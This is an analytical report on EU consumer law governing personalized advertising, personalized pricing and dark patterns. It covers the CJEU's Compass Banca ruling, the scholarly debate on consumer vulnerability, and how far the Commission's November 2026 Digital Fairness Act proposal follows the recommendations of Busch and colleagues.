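*Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) recounts how the Italian competition authority fined the bank Compass Banca €4.7 million in 2019 for the way it sold insurance with personal loans. Customers signed both contracts at the same time. The insurance was optional and included cover for risks unrelated to the loan, but the authority argued that customers widely saw the two as inseparable. It had wanted the bank to leave seven days between the signatures, which the bank considered disproportionate. On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the EU Court of Justice whether the legal concept of the average consumer should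 reflect research on how people really decide, rather than assume perfect rationality, as economic theory does.

The Court ruled on 14 November 2024. It kept the average consumer as the standard but held that courts may consider cognitive biases, provided a bias is shown to be likely to affect a reasonably well-informed and observant person enough to materially distort their behavior. IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the judgment, notes that the mere risk of a bias is not sufficient.

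Busch and colleagues argue that this judgment shows the average-consumer test is flexible enough to include behavioral research and the consumer's situation, so lawmakers need not fundamentally revise it. So the company behind the diet app could not defend itself by saying that a reasonable person ignores countdown clocks. The authority could reply that reasonable people also hurry when an offer is about to disappear, and use the company's trial to show how many did.

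Hinrichs and De Hert read the judgment more cautiously. They think the Court set a rather high threshold, because an authority has to establish the distortion in the circumstances of each case. They also note that the Court did not take up the Italian judges' suggestion that the growing risk of cognitive influence in modern markets calls for greater protection. They expect national courts to reach different conclusions, since the Court left them wide discretion. Courts might therefore disagree on whether 20 extra subscribers out of 500 prove that the clock distorts average behavior. The facts remain as hard to prove as before, although the judgment makes it easier to argue that the diet app acted unfairly.

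### Is every online consumer vulnerable?

The legal scholar Natali Helberger and her co-authors think the problem goes beyond the definition of the average consumer. In a 2021 study for BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organizations, they argued that companies design digital environments to infer or even create weaknesses in their users. Busch and Fletcher quote their claim that vulnerabilities "are the product of digital consumer markets" rather than an unfortunate by-product. The diet app illustrates this argument, because its user need not belong to any vulnerable group. The software monitors all users to detect when each is easiest to persuade.

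Busch and Fletcher cite a 2023 study by Zac and colleagues, who found strong evidence that people in all groups are susceptible to dark patterns, but only weak evidence that the usual markers of vulnerability make much difference. A law that reserves extra protection for a few groups will therefore miss many of the people affected by manipulative designs.

Busch and his co-authors accept much of this but reject the conclusion that all online consumers are vulnerable. If everyone is vulnerable, they argue, the concept no longer distinguishes anyone and becomes legally irrelevant. Children, for instance, would lose out, because the law can protect them more strictly only if it treats them differently from adults. Busch and his colleagues would instead have the average-consumer test take account of structural and situational vulnerability. They also endorse the Commission's view that the directive's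 list of infirmity, age and credulity is not exhaustive, so a person's mood can count too. The diet app's user could then qualify for protection either as an average consumer in a bad moment or as a temporarily vulnerable one.

The remaining disagreement is narrower than the labels suggest, and much of it concerns proof. BEUC's *Digital Fairness for Consumers* (2024), a second study by Helberger and co-authors, proposes adjusting the burden of proof to correct the imbalance of information. DSA Observatory (2026), a policy brief by a research project on the Digital Services Act, argues for reversing it, because companies can hide unfair practices in the architecture of their services. In 2024 Busch and Fletcher proposed that authorities and courts should be able to demand a company's past test data and, where proportionate, order new tests. Access to past data would help if the diet app's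 company had run the trial and kept the results. A reversed burden would help even if it had not, since the company would have to show that its offer was fair. Busch's objection to universal vulnerability does not apply to a reversed burden, because lawmakers could shift the burden for personalized designs without calling anyone vulnerable.

### Fairness by design

The same BEUC study develops the idea of a general duty of "fairness by design", modeled on the GDPR's duty of data protection by design. Traders would have to consider risks to consumers while developing a product. Busch and colleagues doubt that a separate duty to make best efforts would add much, because it would be vague and hard to enforce. They would instead use fairness by design to interpret professional diligence. A court asking whether the diet app's company took proper care would then also look at its decisions during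 development, such as whether to connect the distress score to the sales prompt. They want the standard to stay proportionate so that it does not overburden small firms.

In 2024 Busch and Fletcher had gone further, suggesting that firms using automated systems to personalize their interfaces could have a "duty of care" to test them and ensure that they are fair by design. The two positions are compatible, since this duty would cover only companies that personalize pressure, not every trader. Under the interpretive approach, the authority in the diet app example still has to show that the company fell short of professional diligence and that the offer was likely to distort decisions. A duty to test would let it act if the company had never checked how its clock affected distressed users.

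### What the other EU laws add

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act explicitly bans manipulative interfaces, but only on online platforms, and an app that sells its own diet plan is not one. Even if hosting a public forum made the app a platform, the ban would not apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR already covers. Busch and Fletcher conclude that the ban matters mainly for business users and for designs that influence non-economic behavior, such as what people say online.

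The act would have more effect if the company advertised its countdown offer on a social network. Article 26 prohibits platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, including health data. An inferred eating disorder would probably count as health data. But Busch and colleagues point out that Article 26 does not prohibit targeting based on insecurity, fear or stress. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious harm to users' mental well-being, but this duty applies to the service as a whole, not to a single offer.

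The GDPR applies directly to the diet app. The company must process personal data fairly and transparently, for specified purposes, and use no more than it needs. If it uses health data to target offers, it will normally need explicit consent. Entering her weight to track a diet does not mean a user has agreed to let the company use it to time sales offers. European data protection authorities have also issued guidelines on deceptive designs, but these cover designs that lead people to give up data against their interests, whereas the diet app uses data it already has to sell something. If the user validly agreed to personalized offers, the GDPR protects her much less against the clock itself.

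Article 5 of the AI Act is closest in subject to the diet app example, but its threshold is high. It prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort behavior materially, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An unwanted €40 subscription is unlikely to qualify as significant harm, though a worsened eating disorder might. Busch and Fletcher find the wording on intent confusing, because "purposefully" suggests that intent is necessary, while the same sentence covers techniques that merely have the effect of distorting behavior. A second ban, on exploiting vulnerabilities, is limited to those due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, a list that does not include ordinary distress.

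A 2023 amendment to the Consumer Rights Directive bans manipulative interfaces for financial services sold at a distance, such as insurance sold through an app. The amendment uses almost the same words as the Digital Services Act but is stricter, because it has no exception for practices that other laws already cover. Busch and Fletcher see no good reason to confine the ban to financial services.

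In February 2026, after reviewing most of these acts, Busch and colleagues concluded that none fully covers harmful personalization. But under consumer law, their gap analysis lists only the duties to disclose personalized prices and credit offers. They did not assess whether personalized pressure breaches the directive's bans on misleading and aggressive practices, which Busch and Fletcher had considered flexible enough for most harmful designs. Their analysis therefore shows that traders other than platforms face few specific rules on personalization, but not that the diet app's offer is lawful.

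### The case for leaving the law as it is

Industry groups draw the opposite conclusion from the same list of acts. CCIA Europe (2025), a trade association of technology companies, asked the Commission to strengthen enforcement first, act consistently against dark patterns and recognize the value of personalization to consumers. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), another industry association, argues that a general duty of fairness by design or a new definition of the average consumer would create vague standards. It expects a reversed burden of proof to make companies overly cautious.

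Busch and his co-authors agree with much of this. They too want to keep the average-consumer standard, doubt the value of a separate fairness duty and warn against losing the benefits of personalization. Their 2024 finding that the directive covers most harmful designs also supports the industry's case. But they argue that the existing rules are scattered and protect people differently depending on who targets them. For example, a platform may not use someone's health data to target an advertisement, but no equally specific ban applies to a trader's own website. They add that the most explicit rule, the Digital Services Act's advertising ban, leaves out emotional targeting.

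DIGITALEUROPE says that "the problem lies in uneven enforcement". That fairly describes the false countdown clock, which EU law has banned since 2005, but it fits a clock showing a genuine deadline less well. Even with more staff, an authority would have to persuade a court that a genuine deadline amounts to undue influence, and it would probably need the company's own data to do so.

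## Which new rules does Busch propose, and how far does the Digital Fairness Act proposal follow them?

The European Commission listed five possible measures on personalization in the tender documents for its impact assessment of the Digital Fairness Act. Busch and two colleagues responded to each in February 2026. The Commission's proposal of November follows their advice on advertising that profiles minors or uses sensitive data, but does nearly the opposite of what they advised on vulnerable adults. It would protect these adults from some personalized prices, although Busch and his colleagues thought such protection impractical, and it appears to lack the general ban they wanted on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities.

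| Measure the Commission considered | Busch and colleagues | Proposal of 11 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy opt-out from personalized advertising and offers | Yes, for all traders | No general opt-out in Articles 12 and 13 |
| Opt-in instead of opt-out | Possibly for personalized prices | No opt-in in Articles 12 and 13 |
| Ban on personalized prices that disadvantage children or vulnerable consumers | For minors only, if at all | For both, if harm is reasonably likely (Article 13) |
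| Ban on all traders' advertising that profiles minors or uses sensitive data | Yes | Yes (Article 12) |
| Ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities | Yes, including passing emotional states | Not in Article 12 |

### Stronger rules for riskier practices

Busch and colleagues want the strength of a rule to match the risk of the practice. Lawmakers would identify a harmful use of personalization, weigh its harms against its benefits, and then choose an opt-out, an opt-in or a ban. An opt-out leaves personalization on until the consumer turns it off, while an opt-in requires the consumer to turn it on first. The difference matters because many people never change a default setting.

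The authors suggest that personalized advertising may do less harm than personalized pricing. Under their approach, a shop that recommends running shoes to a runner would only have to offer an opt-out. If it also set a personal price for the shoes, it might need the runner's consent. An advertisement that exploited the runner's distress after an injury would be illegal. The authors don't estimate how large these harms are, so lawmakers could reasonably dispute the ranking.

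### An opt-out that lasts

The proposed opt-out builds on Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one option without profiling for each recommendation system. Busch and colleagues would extend this choice to all traders, and to advertising and offers as well as recommendations. They prefer an opt-out to an opt-in because the rule would be so broad. In their view, requiring consent for every personalized advertisement would be disproportionate as long as people can refuse easily.

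To make refusal easy, they suggest a standardized "privacy button", modeled on the button that EU law recently introduced for withdrawing from online contracts. An opt-out would also have to remain in effect after the user closes and reopens the app. On this point, they cite an Amsterdam court's October 2025 judgment in a case that the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta.

A button on every website could still become a nuisance. Someone who uses 50 websites on both a phone and a laptop might have to press it 100 times, but only twice if each browser stored the choice and sent it to every site. Busch and colleagues therefore prefer controls at device or browser level where possible. They cite Europe's cookie rules, which they consider a failure, as an example of the "click fatigue" that site-by-site choices can cause.

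Websites would have to obey the browser's signal, or the scheme could fail as the voluntary privacy standard of 2002 did. The scheme would also give companies that make browsers and phones more influence over other companies' advertising. One of these companies, Apple, is among the CERRE members that supported or gave input to the project. Lawmakers would need to regulate how these companies present the choice, since a confusing menu in one browser could affect millions of people on every site they visit.

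According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Articles 12 and 13 of the proposal prohibit certain practices in personalized advertising and pricing but give consumers no general right to opt out of the rest. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* ("five reasons why the Digital Fairness Act is a wimpy law"), likewise writes that other forms of personalized advertising would remain legal. The GDPR already lets people object to the use of their data for direct marketing, but they have to object to each company separately.

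The Commission did choose opt-outs for addictive design. Under Article 17, companies would largely have to let users switch off features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that this leaves too much work to users. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, reports that the Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it feared disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Yet in the Commission's public consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. That figure excludes people who opposed EU action and covers only addictive features, so it is weak evidence of how many people would want personalized advertising switched off by default.

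Domínguez de Olazábal expects the off switches to repeat the problem with cookie banners, where companies made refusal tedious and the resulting frustration became an argument against privacy law. Busch and colleagues share this worry about personalization, but would address it by moving the switch to the browser. EDRi's *A fair digital future at risk* would instead change the default by requiring explicit consent to tracking and personalized pricing, on the principle that people should never have to opt out of exploitation. BEUC's March 2026 checklist, *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, also asks that apps and websites not personalize content by default.

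A browser-level control would narrow the gap between supporters of opt-in and opt-out, because one refusal would cover every site. It wouldn't help people who never look for the setting, but the browser could solve that by asking every user once, when they first open it. This approach would fall between opt-in and opt-out, and it would spare people most of the clicking that both sides dislike.

### Personalized prices

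Busch and colleagues raise the possibility of an opt-in for riskier practices, such as personalized pricing. Their position is close to EDRi's and to that of Esposito and Wiedemann, who argue that traders already need consent under the GDPR. If Esposito and Wiedemann are right, an opt-in rule would mainly make an existing duty explicit, though a consumer authority could then enforce it without first having to show that data protection law requires consent. A hotel with few rivals could still charge €120 to everyone who has not opted in, and guests who cannot afford that price would have to agree to profiling.

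They are more skeptical of a ban, even one limited to children and vulnerable consumers, because they expect that traders would find it difficult in practice to tell when it applies. The law would have to define the vulnerable group clearly, and traders would have to recognize its members. A shop may see a birth date in a customer's account, but it normally cannot see that the customer is credulous. They conclude that a ban should cover only minors, if lawmakers adopt one at all.

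The Commission went further. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 13 would prohibit personalized pricing when three conditions are met:

- The trader bases the price on profiling.
- It does so "in a manner that is reasonably likely to cause harm".
- It knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

The harm condition probably allows some discounts. A cinema that profiles a 16-year-old and offers a cheaper ticket is unlikely to harm them. But a discount can do harm if, for example, a gaming company uses it to draw a child into spending more than they had planned. A higher price is a more obvious harm, though traders may argue that a surcharge of one or two euros is too small to count.

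The words "reasonable certainty" come from the Digital Services Act's ban on profiling minors for advertising. Busch and colleagues recommended this model so that traders could predict whether a ban on personalized pricing applied to them. A game shop would be reasonably certain that a customer is a minor if the customer had entered a birth date in 2012, but probably not if it knew only that the customer likes cartoons. Courts would have to decide whether the shop is certain enough when its software estimates an 80% chance that the customer is under 18.

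Traders would not have to process additional personal data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. This keeps them from using Article 13 to justify demanding everyone's identity card, but it also gives them an incentive not to find out. Meineck objects that minors and vulnerable adults could still receive personalized prices whenever the trader is not sufficiently certain of their status. The Commission leaves age checks to the EU KIDS Act, a separate proposal on protecting children online. Busch and colleagues also wanted the Digital Fairness Act to rely on standards set elsewhere, namely the guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act.

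The knowledge requirement partly answers their objection to protecting vulnerable adults. A trader that cannot recognize a vulnerable customer does not break the law, so it need not fear an unpredictable ban. As a result, Article 13 may protect few adults. It should apply to a company that raises prices for customers it has labeled "fragile senior", an example BEUC gives from commercial profiles. It may not apply to a company whose software never labels these people but charges them more because they rarely compare offers. An authority would have to show that someone at the company knew what the software had found, or that the software's finding counts as the company's knowledge.

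BEUC's checklist would avoid the problem by allowing prices based on tracking or profiling only if they are reductions, whoever the customer is. Meineck similarly wants no profiling-based surcharges for anyone. If the hotel's genuine list price were €90, it could still offer the thriftiest guest a room for €60 but could not charge the biggest spender €120. An inspector would need to know only the list price and the price the guest paid, not the guest's age or state of mind.

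Reductions-only pricing is simpler than Article 13 and would protect more people. But it works only if the hotel cannot easily inflate its list price, as does Esposito's proposal to disclose an impersonal price. Busch and colleagues do not discuss it, although it would fit their aim of keeping the benefits of personalization while removing an identified harm.

### Advertising to minors and advertising based on sensitive data

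The proposal is closest to the February report on advertising. Article 12 would prohibit advertising based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses special categories of data under the GDPR, such as health or religious belief. The Digital Services Act already imposes both bans on online platforms. Busch and colleagues wanted to extend them to all traders, to protect consumers and to let platforms and other traders compete under the same rules. For example, a pharmacy's own website could then no more target advertising based on an illness than a platform could.

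They also recommended that businesses already complying with sector rules not face duplicate requirements. Article 12 follows this approach by exempting online platforms to the extent that the Digital Services Act already covers them.

The ban on using sensitive data has no "reasonable certainty" condition, so it is easier to apply than the rules for minors and vulnerable adults. It may also cover sensitive traits that a trader only infers. *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), by the data-policy think tank Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), notes that the EU Court of Justice has extended the special categories of data to data from which someone can infer a sensitive trait with sufficient likelihood. A trader that deduces a pregnancy from a shopping basket could therefore fall under the ban, even if the customer never disclosed it.

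Much of what advertisers want to know is not sensitive in this legal sense, so, as Meineck points out, they could still sort adults by wealth, parenthood or whether they "shop like crazy". Meineck would prohibit tracking and profiling for advertising altogether and rely on contextual advertising, such as ads for sports equipment in a fitness app. BEUC asks lawmakers only to consider such a ban. Busch and colleagues reject it for ordinary advertising because they think consumers would lose relevant content. Contextual advertising keeps only some of that relevance. Using a fitness app suggests an interest in sport, but reading a general news site reveals much less about what someone might want to buy.

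### Advertising that exploits a weak moment

A ban on using sensitive data would not cover emotional targeting, so Busch and colleagues also want to ban personalized dark patterns and personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. They want the advertising ban worded broadly enough to include temporary states such as fear. They admit that unfair personalization will be hard to separate from permissible persuasion. For example, few people would want to prohibit a gym from advertising in January, even though the advertisement appeals to guilt about Christmas dinners.

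This recommendation could be consistent with their view that traders cannot reliably recognize vulnerable adults when setting prices. A ban on prices that disadvantage vulnerable people requires the trader to know who is vulnerable, but a ban on exploiting fear could apply to the trader's own conduct. A company that selects an audience because it is frightened knows its own selection criteria, though this distinction is weaker if software finds the frightened people by itself. Lawmakers could also use the distinction to protect adults from unfair prices, by prohibiting prices that use an inferred vulnerability instead of prices shown to vulnerable people.

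The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the impact assessment's preferred option included a ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but that Article 12 does not contain one. The omission is surprising because the European Commission presents the proposal as a response to its mandate to tackle online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes". The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act Proposal*, a summary of the legislative package, also lists unfair personalization that targets vulnerabilities among the problems the act is meant to solve.

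CIPL would probably welcome the omission. It argued in May, before the text was public, that vulnerability is subjective and changes over time. An alcohol advertisement may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone recovering from addiction. To avoid showing it to people in recovery, a company might have to monitor everyone's health, finances and psychological traits, and might avoid privacy technologies that would hide this information. A rule meant to protect vulnerable people would then expose them to more profiling.

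This is a serious objection to a duty to keep certain advertisements away from vulnerable people. It applies less to the ban that Busch and colleagues describe, because a company can comply by not using signs of distress to choose its audience. Articles 12 and 13 also state that traders need not process more data to identify minors or vulnerable consumers. CIPL's own recommendation is closer to Busch's approach than its criticism of vulnerability rules suggests, because CIPL would define unfair conduct instead of creating a new class of vulnerable people. Its examples include personalization that is deceptive or deliberately bypasses what the user intended.

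Other articles would cover part of the gap. Article 10 would prohibit every trader from designing online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. The diet app's personalized countdown could fall under this ban, since the company controls the app's interface. Article 10 applies less clearly to an advertisement that the company places on someone else's website and times to reach people when they feel insecure.

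Busch and colleagues favored stronger rules for personalized dark patterns, but Article 10(1) does not single these out for such rules. The proposal adds a blacklist of ten manipulative designs, including fake notifications and repeated requests to reverse a decision. The Commission could extend this list without a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome that power and would extend it to the whole list of banned practices, online and offline. The Commission could later use this power to add particular personalized designs, but EU treaty law does not allow it to change essential elements of legislation this way, and companies would probably challenge a broad addition.

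Article 5(3) would also extend the definition of vulnerability beyond disability, age and credulity to include misfortunes and other circumstances grave enough to impair a person's judgment. Sibony and colleagues read this as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances, which Busch and colleagues had also wanted the law to acknowledge. But requiring the circumstances to be grave could exclude much of what they had in mind. Domínguez de Olazábal says that exhaustion, loneliness and financial pressure change how people respond to selling. A recent bereavement would probably be grave enough, but a bad week at work probably would not, even if an advertiser could detect it and profit from it.

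### AI agents

Domínguez de Olazábal lists AI agents that act on people's behalf among the subjects of the proposal, and thinks the rules on them deserve their own analysis. Sibony and colleagues also put off judging how well the proposal would protect people who use agents. Article 17 covers certain AI interactions that encourage compulsive use, such as a chatbot that keeps someone talking, which is a different problem from the one in Busch's work on software that shops for people.

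BEUC had asked lawmakers in March to examine how consumer law applies when AI makes or changes a contract, and to protect consumers against unexpected actions by AI, such as an agent booking a nonrefundable room for the wrong week. It also wants consumers to keep their right to information before they enter a contract, even if AI-based contracting requires a tailored way of providing it. Busch's agentic disclosure would be one such way.

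Agents could also make the rules on personalization harder to apply. If a 15-year-old uses an agent to buy headphones, the shop may see a payment method and a delivery address but none of the browsing that would suggest a teenager. The shop would then be less likely to know the buyer's age with reasonable certainty. An agent could fix this by telling the shop that its user is a minor or that its user refuses personalized prices. This would move the browser-level control that Busch and colleagues prefer into the agent.

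### Enforcement and the next steps

Any breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice under Article 5(4)(c). For widespread infringements with an EU dimension, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. These powers are a main reason for replacing the directive with a regulation, since the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. Article 29 would also prohibit conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules.

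The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion in harm to consumers each year, according to Domínguez de Olazábal. This figure includes the value of lost time, so it is not directly comparable with the Fitness Check's earlier estimate of €7.9 billion for the total financial harm from the problems it identified. Neither figure shows how much the articles on personalization would contribute.

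The consumer group BEUC supported the proposal in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), issued the day before the proposal was published, and urged Parliament and Council to stand behind its aims. The retail associations Ecommerce Europe, EuroCommerce and Independent Retail Europe said the day after publication that the proposal would overburden law-abiding shops. They want better enforcement first, especially against sellers from outside the EU, and object to strict new rules on price comparisons. Busch and colleagues also warned against burdening traders who do not cause the problems. But a retailer that does not profile its customers would have little to change under Articles 12 and 13, so the objection about burdens is stronger against other parts of the act.

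Parliament and Council had not taken positions on the text when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog described it on 12 November, but both had asked for action in general terms. Parliament has called for laws on targeted advertising, dark patterns and addictive design in resolutions since 2023, and in February 2026 the Council recognized "the need to address existing regulatory gaps". Either could ask to restore the ban on exploitative advertising or to limit Article 13 to minors. Under the proposal, the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force, which the blog considers a short time for companies to redesign their interfaces.
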